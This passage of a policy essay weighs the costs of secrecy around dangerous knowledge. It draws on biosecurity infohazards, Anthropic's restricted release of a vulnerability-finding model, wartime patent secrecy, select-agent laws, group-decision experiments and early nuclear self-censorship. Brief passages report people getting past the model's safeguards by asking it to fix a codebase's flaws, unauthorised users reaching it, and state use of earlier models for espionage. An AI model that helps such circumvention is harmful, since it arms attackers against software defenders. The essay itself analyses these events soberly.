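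Expert 9 doubts that this helps attackers much. An adversary capable of exploiting advances in biotechnology can probably read the literature already, and one without the skills would struggle to use a new idea. The second point is weaker, because al-Qaeda's leaders became interested in biological weapons without the skills to make them. Expert 9 accepts that tone and audience matter, and would treat briefing policymakers differently from publishing an opinion article.

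Advocates who keep their reasons secret can lose the partners they most need. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* quotes one of its author's mentors, who said that advocates in the effective altruist community could not fully disclose why they wanted particular policies, so they couldn't win others' support or invite scrutiny. The mentor said this made people suspicious and was "already leading to a backlash" against effective altruism in biosecurity. Another contributor described a professor at a leading university who sympathised with the movement's concern for the long-term future but couldn't understand how its biosecurity people expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss.

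Both remarks are anonymous and second-hand, and the post names no policy that failed because of the backlash. Still, the professor's suspicion is more telling than the suspicion opponents normally show in politics, because the professor already shared the advocates' aims and would have been an obvious person to recruit.

Advocates who instead cite natural pandemics or laboratory accidents, as one reply to the post recommended, may arouse suspicion later. An official who learns that a measure presented as protection against influenza was really meant for an engineered pathogen may wonder what else the advocate left out.

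Expert 10 warns that candour can also do harm, because describing frightening and seemingly outlandish scenarios can damage a person's credibility, which can be hard to regain. The grantmaker from Effective Giving who replied to the post suggested starting with subjects that are much less dangerous to discuss, such as how best to maintain the international norm against biological weapons. Partners who have seen an advocate reason well about those subjects may more readily accept that a few details are left out of discussions of more dangerous ones.

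### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Exclusion also changes how insiders listen. In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg was advising Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government for the first time. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had worked for the Pentagon and RAND and was a respected analyst of the Vietnam War. Kissinger had handled top secret material as a consultant, but the blog Phawker quotes Ellsberg telling him to expect "maybe fifteen or twenty" special clearances as well.

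Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger about secret information, from his memoir *Secrets*. Ellsberg said that Kissinger would soon be aware only that he had this information and most others didn't, and would think that "all those other people are fools." After two or three years he would learn that secret information leaves out a great deal, is often inaccurate and can mislead him as much as a newspaper can. In the meantime he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances, because he would be asking himself as they talked, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg warned that asking this is so tiring that people eventually stop listening.

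The account is Ellsberg's own, and he published it decades later, when he was famous for opposing secrecy. But the process he describes doesn't require vanity. An official is right to discount advice that depends on a fact the adviser lacks, but discounting all advice is much easier than checking which advice depends on that fact. Some outsiders are right anyway. Andreas Rummel had not seen the gene sequence that Stephen Arnon withheld from him, but he still suspected that the supposedly new botulinum toxin was a hybrid of known types.

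Ellsberg's timetable also fits the biosecurity interviews fairly well. Expert 7, who is senior and has heard many of the field's secrets, finds most of them unimpressive, whereas someone who has just heard their first secret has nothing to compare it with.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic had to draw up a list of who could use the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, much as governments have long kept lists of people with clearances. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without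 detecting the problem.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, names eleven outside launch partners. Nine were large technology companies: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network supplier Cisco, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The announcement gives only a general criterion for choosing the partners, that their systems make up a very large part of what attackers around the world can target.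 Maintainers of open-source software could apply separately.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a more specific criterion for this group, which is that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had hardly covered. Every new member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

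This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of invitations, but it favours large suppliers because it measures the importance of an organisation's software. A hospital that runs old software written by somebody else would rank low, though its patients would suffer if attackers got in. An agency that writes little code but tells thousands of hospitals what to repair first would also rank low.

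### The agencies that had to wait

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency was using the model, even though the Defense Department, which oversees it, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department's AI testing centre reportedly had access as well.

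Anthropic had briefed CISA about Mythos Preview, and Axios could not establish why the agency lacked access. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, so it may have been slow to ask. Its lack of access also affected security teams across many industries, which rely on CISA to share intelligence and help them set priorities. CISA received full access in June, about two months after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House had not clearly told the agency how to use the model.

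The White House also acted as a gatekeeper. At the end of April it opposed a plan to give Mythos Preview to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported objection was that Anthropic lacked the computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said talks with the government about adding more organisations were continuing.

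The European Union waited longer for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the first organisations to get it, and EU officials had been pressing for it since April. In May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The following week, OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

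Anthropic invited ENISA to join after a meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU had to set up suitable security safeguards before ENISA could get access. The two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. So some of the delay came from Europe's concerns about Anthropic, in addition to the company's own caution.

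ENISA began testing the successor model, Mythos 5, in September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measures the three-month delay from that model's release to selected partners. But the first Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview since April or earlier, so ENISA was at least five months behind them. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Britain's AI security institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original, didn't have 5.1 either. The Commission and ENISA are now planning a European system for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

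### The order of 12 June

Negotiations with ENISA had barely begun when the US government intervened. In June Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to approved organisations and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

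The order was meant to exclude foreigners, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order was supposed to protect.

The US government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had provided only verbal evidence that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order and concluded that other public models could do the same. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

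Like biosecurity newcomers who hear a verdict without the reasons, Anthropic had to guess what the evidence was before it could respond. The statement is one side's account, and the government may have known something it did not share. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company agreed to steps intended to limit abuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. That suggests officials had a concern that ordinary safeguards could address, though it doesn't show that they needed to cut everyone off in the meantime.

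The order did not affect all organisations equally. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. She describes ENISA as cut off, although at the start of June the agency had only an invitation, not access. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations for longer. When ENISA could get access thus depended on its nationality as well as on how useful or trustworthy it was.

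### What defenders had fixed by November

Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic posted on 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Companies that owned the affected software could often act quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

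Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who had to deal with reports from a model that most of them couldn't use. Anthropic posts a running count of these reports. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserved the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) published the later ones:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
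| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without a patch tripled. For every new patch, Anthropic sent about six and a half new reports. The reports covered only a small part of what its models had found. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

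The table probably makes the repair effort look somewhat worse than it was. Maintainers may fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. The figures also leave out the partners' own software. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have.

The main shortage was of skilled people's time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits could also pay for the model to write patches, but a person still had to check them and decide whether to release them. Giving maintainers more money might have done as much good as sending more invitations.

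Outsiders have found it hard to judge these results. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the May data because Anthropic reported so many flaws and so few patches. He objected that the company withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The shortage of maintainers explains much of the gap between flaws and patches, but he couldn't check that explanation either.

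Anthropic partly meets the demand for proof by publishing a hash for each finding in its public ledger. A hash is a string of characters computed from the full description of the finding. It doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the company releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic therefore can't invent a finding afterwards or quietly rewrite one. The ledger had 7,349 entries in early November. Outsiders still can't judge whether a finding is important until Anthropic releases the description. The method would also be harder to use for a biological threat whose details the holder never intends to publish.

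### The case for starting with a few

The main defence of Project Glasswing is that giving everyone early access would have given it to attackers too. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) noted at the launch that China had already used Anthropic's earlier models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. Attackers need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find and repair many and distribute the fixes, so a simultaneous release would probably have favoured attackers at first.

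The backlog supports this defence. If anyone could have used Mythos Preview in April, many more people would have found flaws, but the number of maintainers available to fix them would have been the same. Thousands of unfixed flaws would have been easy to find.

Unauthorised people can get access even when the list of partners is short. Computerworld relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of unauthorised users had reached Mythos and was using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting in an intruder, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. But a company can shut off a model that it runs on its own systems or through cloud providers, as Anthropic did on 12 June, whereas a government can't take back a DNA sequence once it has been shared. Anthropic could therefore take more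 risks in adding partners than a biologist can in sharing a pathogen's genome.

The defence explains why Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public, but not why CISA had to wait until June. Nobody argued that the agency's staff would use the model for attacks. Excluding a body that advises other defenders removes one potential source of leaks, but it may leave thousands of organisations without good advice, including many that will never be important enough to be invited themselves.

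Early access is also less useful the longer an organisation has to wait for it. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations. If a rival's model had appeared after six months, an agency that joined at the start would have had six months to prepare, while one that joined three months later would have had three.

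On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme that security professionals can apply to join without waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. It has three levels of access, depending on the applicant's work, and all three include Mythos 5.1. The original partners move to a level called Specialized Access.

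## What experiments and historical data show about the cost of secrecy

Individual cases can show that secrecy did harm, but not how much harm it usually does. Measuring that requires a large number of secrets, similar information that stayed public, and a record of what people later did with both. The US patent office created something close to this during the Second World War.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

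From July 1940, the patent office could withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports about 11,200 such orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. They covered fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who broke an order risked two years in prison and had no right of appeal.

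Technical staff from four agencies reviewed the applications. One recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four agencies had to agree to lift it, so one overcautious reviewer could keep a harmless invention secret. Officials at the time thought the reviewers were careful, though one admitted a "natural tendency" to play safe and leave orders in force.

Gross couldn't measure the effect of secrecy by comparing secret inventions with public ones, because officials had chosen the important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret inventions more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. A citation is a reference to earlier related work, and in those years it usually came from the patent examiner. Gross instead compared inventions that had been kept secret for different lengths of time. Almost all the secrecy orders ended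 together on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 had usually been secret for years and one filed in 1945 for only months. If secrecy did no harm to later work, secret inventions from both years should have had about the same citation advantage over public ones.

Across all the inventions, Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on whether later patents cited them. He found an effect only among inventors and firms without a contract with the government's wartime research office. Their secret inventions from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than inventions that officials had reviewed but left public, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may be why they show no such effect.

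The drop in citations doesn't look like a chance result of dividing the sample into groups. It shrank fairly steadily as the period of secrecy got shorter, and nothing like it appeared among inventions that officials reviewed but didn't restrict. The drop also came from other firms, while the owners of the secret inventions cited them as much as ever, as one would expect if outsiders didn't know about the inventions.

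Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work. The gap was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then faded. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on work, rather than a permanent loss of ideas. Patents did not list citations until 1947, so he also traced new technical words from patent titles into later titles. The results were similar, though fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents.

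Secrecy orders also changed what inventors worked on. If the patent office had made all of a firm's wartime applications in a field secret, the firm's chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 fell by about 27 percentage points compared with a firm that had almost none made secret. For a firm with a quarter of its applications secret, this implies a fall of about 7 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was much stronger for small firms. Some of them may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets, which don't appear in patent records.

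This second result is harder to apply to research on catastrophic risk, because a secrecy order stopped a firm from both describing and selling its invention. Gross searched the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues for new chemical terms from patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Firms may have left a field because they lost money rather than because they lacked information. Biologists who can't publish lose something comparable, since careers in science depend on papers, but nobody has measured whether they react as firms did.

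The total cost to the country may have been modest, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. The orders did hide the technology. Until 1945, new words from secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than new words from public ones, but their use jumped once the orders ended.

### Anthrax research after the security laws

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American offices, infecting 22 people and killing five. Congress then tightened control over a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, called select agents, through the USA PATRIOT Act that October and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act the next June. These laws restrict materials and people much more than information. A scientist can publish a paper about anthrax, but can't keep the listed bacteria without registering, passing a security check and working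 in an approved laboratory. Some people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, can't handle them at all. Any cost of these laws is therefore only indirect evidence about the cost of withholding knowledge.

In 2010 Dias and colleagues published a study of the laws' effects in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws didn't cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers per million dollars of research funding. The last two columns below follow from them by division:

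| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not restricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

When the study came out, The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported the fall in anthrax papers from 17 to 3. But papers on the unrestricted bacterium also became more expensive, so part of the rise in cost per paper had nothing to do with the laws. Without that part, an anthrax paper cost nearly four times as much as before, and an Ebola paper one and a half times as much.

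Even the smaller figures may overstate the effect of the laws. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the type of research, and that experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories had become more expensive. Universities also expected scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants. Another possible reason is that funding for these subjects rose steeply after the attacks, and new money often goes first into buildings, equipment and training. These are fair objections, although Morse had some reason to defend the rules, having co-chaired the committee that designed an earlier version of them.

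After the laws passed, the number of papers still rose, more institutions took part, and research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper laboratories. More new scientists entered the field, although many soon left. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, most researchers perceived more collaboration than before but said moving organisms between laboratories had become slow and tedious. In a separate survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

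Even people burdened by a restriction can support it when they know what it covers and how to comply. Researchers who work with select agents can look up the list of regulated agents, but newcomers to biosecurity who hear only that a topic is hazardous have nothing similar to consult.

### Why groups miss what only one member knows

While Gross and Dias studied whole industries and research fields, psychologists have studied small groups in which each person knows something different, beginning with Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). The paper starts with an example in which three people must choose between two options, A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two of the other six facts for A, which no one else knows.

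Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they pooled everything, they would have seven facts for A and four for B, and would choose A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best answer from their own share of the facts.

Discussion can fail to solve the problem because a fact that three people know has three chances to come up. Suppose each person mentions each fact they know 30% of the time. A fact known to all three then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%, compared with 30% for a fact known to one person. On average the group will hear 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, so B looks slightly better even though nobody is hiding anything. Stasser and Titus add that people also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which is B at the start.

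To test this, Stasser and Titus asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good qualities and the others had four each. When every student read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When the facts were divided so that each student saw only two of that candidate's strengths, only 18% of 38 groups chose the best candidate, even though the students knew the others might have different information. Discussion often made things worse. In one version, 61% of the students preferred an inferior candidate before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. The seven groups that chose the best candidate when the facts were divided all happened to include at least two students who had favoured that candidate from the start.

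Many later experiments have found the same. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and estimated that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Groups also decided better when their members shared more of their unique facts, with a correlation of 0.56, according to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). That is a strong correlation for psychology, and squaring it suggests that differences in sharing are associated with about 31% of the variation in how well groups decide. The proportion of the conversation spent on unique facts correlated less strongly with decision quality, at 0.25.

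*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which most groups chose the inferior option even though people were paid to choose well. Students' lack of incentive therefore isn't the only reason groups fail in these experiments.

Groups of language models repeat many of the human failures, according to *Consilience* (2026), which describes 65 tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado in which every model receives the common facts and one private clue. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) sets out a way to check that such tasks aren't simply too hard. A single model with all the facts should succeed at least about 80% of the time, and models with partial facts no more than about 20% before they talk. The models have no careers to protect, so fear of looking foolish is probably not the only cause of these failures,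 though the models may have picked up human habits from human writing.

### How much this applies to secrets

Participants in these experiments are free to share what they know. Compartmentalisation forbids this, so it can turn an ordinary problem into a hidden profile and then prevent the conversation that might solve it. But dividing the facts misleads people only when the division is lopsided. Stasser and Titus give another case with the same seven facts for A and four for B, in which each person sees three of the facts for A and two of those for B, so everyone prefers A before the discussion starts. The experimenters deliberately designed the lopsided case, and no one knows how often real groups face it.

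Secrecy in research on catastrophic risk is likely to bias outsiders' judgments, because experts decide what to withhold based on what it says. If they publish the reasons a pathogen would be hard to build but hide a discovery that makes it easier, outsiders will see only the reassuring facts and worry too little, however carefully they reason. Experts may also hide the reason a method fails, which would make outsiders worry too much.

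Lifting a restriction may not be enough for a group to find the best answer. One calculation cited by Nicholson and colleagues suggests that almost half of groups would still fail after exchanging every fact, because people judge new evidence by whether it fits the view they already have. Hearing other people's conclusions early makes this worse. In one experiment, 61% of participants found the best answer when they did not know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. Groups that exchanged facts before stating their preferences succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that stated their preferences first.

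A newcomer to biosecurity who asks a senior colleague about a hazard is often told the conclusion but never the facts behind it. Where colleagues are free to talk, the experiments suggest that an easy improvement is to ask junior people what they know before anyone senior gives an opinion. Assigning people to argue for each option seems to help less. In one study, it brought out more unshared facts but didn't improve the decision. Nicholson and colleagues had better results when they asked groups to imagine that their choice had gone badly wrong and to explain why.

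Some evidence favours small, close groups. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups clues to a crime. Strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who already knew each other did best when important clues were divided among the members. This gives limited support to MIRI's idea that researchers would think more freely in a closed room, because familiar colleagues can pool what they know but can't supply a fact that none of them has.

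### When less communication helps

The best theoretical argument for limiting communication comes from *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman. He simulated researchers choosing between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, they try the method they currently think is better, then use the rules of probability to update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the researchers they are linked to.

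In Zollman's simulations of researchers choosing between an old method and a new one, groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours took longer to agree than groups in which everyone heard every result, but they were more often right. Researchers who go back to the old method stop producing evidence about the new one. If the new method is better but has an unlucky start, and everyone hears about it, they may all give up at once, and nobody will run the experiments that would correct the mistake. When each researcher hears from only two neighbours, the bad news travels slowly, so some people keep testing the new method and their results eventually persuade the others.

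As a simplified example, suppose the new method is better and five teams are testing it. If they pool their results from the start, there might be a 10% chance that early bad luck makes them all give up. If they work separately, each team has less evidence and might have a 30% chance of giving up, but the chance that all five give up is only 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. The teams therefore do better working separately, as long as one that persists can later persuade the rest.

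Zollman's later paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives a historical example of a well-known result discouraging the work that would have shown it was wrong. In 1954 a large study of stomach tissue failed to detect bacteria that were there, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

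Braden Kelley's *The Surprising Downside of Collaboration in Problem-Solving* describes a study in which teams had 25 minutes to work out who was behind an imaginary terrorist attack and what the target was. The most closely connected teams gathered 5% more information because their members didn't repeat each other's searches. The least connected teams, however, came up with 17.5% more theories and solutions and were more likely to find the right one, because they were less likely to copy a neighbour's mistake.

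But the theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran Zollman's model with a wider range of assumptions. Fewer links between researchers helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few researchers, each produced little data per round and the two methods were almost equally good. With more people, more data or a bigger difference between the methods, a fully connected group was about as likely as a less connected one to find the better method, and found it sooner. They therefore doubted that such models justify telling real scientists to communicate less.

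Defenders of secrecy could reasonably reply that catastrophic risk is exactly this kind of problem, because the field is small and has little data, since nobody can run a trial pandemic. But this supports a different arrangement from the one most secret fields have. Zollman's researchers all work on the same question and produce evidence, and although they have few links, every result can eventually influence everyone. In a closed inner circle, the members talk constantly, so they can all settle on an answer too early, while people outside can't run their own tests. With the supposed botulinum toxin H, for example, one team had the bacteria and everyone else had to wait. Outsiders who do hear from the circle usually get only its conclusion, which they may copy without seeing the evidence.

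Compartmentalisation doesn't produce the benefit either, because each team works on a different piece of the problem. To get the benefit, a secret project would have to set several teams to work on the same question, keep them apart for a while and then let them compare results. That is expensive, and more people would learn the secret. A funder can also preserve the variety by paying for an unpopular line of research, without hiding anyone's results.

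### The harm that secrecy prevented

These studies all measure the costs of secrecy. Weighing those costs requires some idea of what secrecy prevented, which is much harder to observe. Gross could show that secret inventions stayed out of books and patents, but not whether Germany or Japan would have copied them, or how that would have affected the war.

The laws on dangerous organisms have a similar gap. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported no thefts of select agents, and only one sample was confirmed lost in 3,412 transfers. It is hard to say whether this was an improvement, because many laboratories didn't have to report what they held before the laws. When the FBI asked for a list of laboratories with anthrax in 2001, the list was probably incomplete. The spores in the letters apparently came from a federal laboratory, so the attacker may have been authorized to work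 there.

Morse describes one case in which a rule might have helped. In May 1995 an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group used forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. No law prevented him from having them. The supplier became suspicious only when he called to complain about the delay and described his experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The controls that followed would make such an order much harder to place, but nobody knows whether he would have hurt anyone.

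Waiting for data will not help much with the worst catastrophes. Suppose a restriction halves the yearly chance of an attack, from one in 500 to one in 1,000. The chance of seeing no attack over ten years is about 98% without the restriction and 99% with it, so a decade without an attack is almost no evidence that the restriction works. But if the attack would kill a million people, the restriction saves an expected 1,000 lives a year. A delay in developing a vaccine or treatment could lead to as many deaths, and researchers would have a better chance of measuring those.

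## Voluntary silence and review before publication

Someone has to decide whether to publish a dangerous finding long before anyone can count the deaths caused by publishing or withholding it. Since 1939 scientists, companies and governments have made four well-known attempts to settle such decisions in advance: one in nuclear physics (which took two tries), one in influenza research and two in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes.

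| Attempt | Who decided | Whom it bound | What they withheld | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, 1939 | Leo Szilard and a few colleagues, by appeal | Nobody | Neutron measurements, for a few weeks | A French team published anyway |
| Physics, 1940–42 | Gregory Breit's committee, with journal editors | Authors in American journals, by consent | Most new work on fission | The details stayed out of print, but a Soviet reader noticed the gap |
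| Cryptography, 1977–81 | Authors, after hearing from the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nobody | Very little | The scheme faded away |
| Influenza, 2011–12 | Authors and journals, on a US board's advice; the Dutch government | One team, through export law | Methods and mutations, for some months | Both papers appeared in full |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the US government | The companies' own staff | Methods and dates of discovery | Rumours, then a public warning |

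### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

In January 1939, two chemists in Berlin reported that uranium struck by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Physicists soon understood that the uranium nucleus had split. Whether this could lead to a bomb depended largely on how many new neutrons each split released. If each split causes two more, 80 rounds take about a millionth of a second in a bomb and produce 2^80 splits, or about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

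Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February 1939, before anyone had measured how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. He suggested that if the number was greater than one, physicists might keep the result out of print, because certain governments could use it to build extremely dangerous bombs. In March, he and Walter Zinn found at Columbia University that it was greater than one, and so did Enrico Fermi's group there. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with his colleagues. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to hold them.

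Joliot's team published the same discovery in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard's allies tried again at the end of the month, cabling a proposal that physicists submit papers to journals to establish their dates but delay publication. The French team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. They also complained that Szilard had promised a cable after his February letter and never sent it. On 22 April they published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

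Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg separately wrote to the German authorities about the military possibilities, and George Thomson in London approached the British government. Szilard had feared this, though the discovery of fission was already public and somebody would probably have measured the neutrons soon anyway.

Joliot's refusal is often given as an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which someone acts on a well-meaning misjudgement. But Joliot was also racing his rivals for credit, and he had no assurance that they would keep quiet if he did.

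### Breit's committee and the graphite measurements

By spring 1940 Europe was at war and more physicists were willing to withhold results. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, to set up a review committee. Editors sent it papers on fission. Its members reviewed them by post and asked the author to delay publication if they saw a danger, though the committee had no legal power.

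Under Breit's arrangement, authors who waited could still prove they were first, because a journal recorded when it received a paper and printed it after the war. Louis Turner's paper on getting atomic energy from the common kind of uranium, for example, reached the *Physical Review* in May 1940 and appeared in 1946. But in June 1940, while the committee was starting work, the journal printed the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium, and British physicists protested.

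The most valuable secret of that year probably concerned graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite, which was cheap and plentiful, absorbed very few and so might work. Szilard asked them not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, Szilard later recalled, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard.

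In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite in Heidelberg and got a figure that was much too high, probably because of impurities. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water whose main source was a plant in Norway that saboteurs and bombers later attacked. If Bothe had seen the Columbia measurement, he would have had good reason to look for a mistake in his own.

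This is probably the best case for voluntary secrecy in the history of science, but people often overstate it. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised that impurities could explain Bothe's result. German army officials apparently knew that purer graphite might work but judged it too expensive. The German programme was also far smaller than the American one, so a correct measurement might not have given Germany a bomb, or even a working reactor.

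### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a 28-year-old Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American fission researchers had almost entirely stopped publishing on the subject. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence was a sign of intense secret work and that the Soviet Union should start its own.

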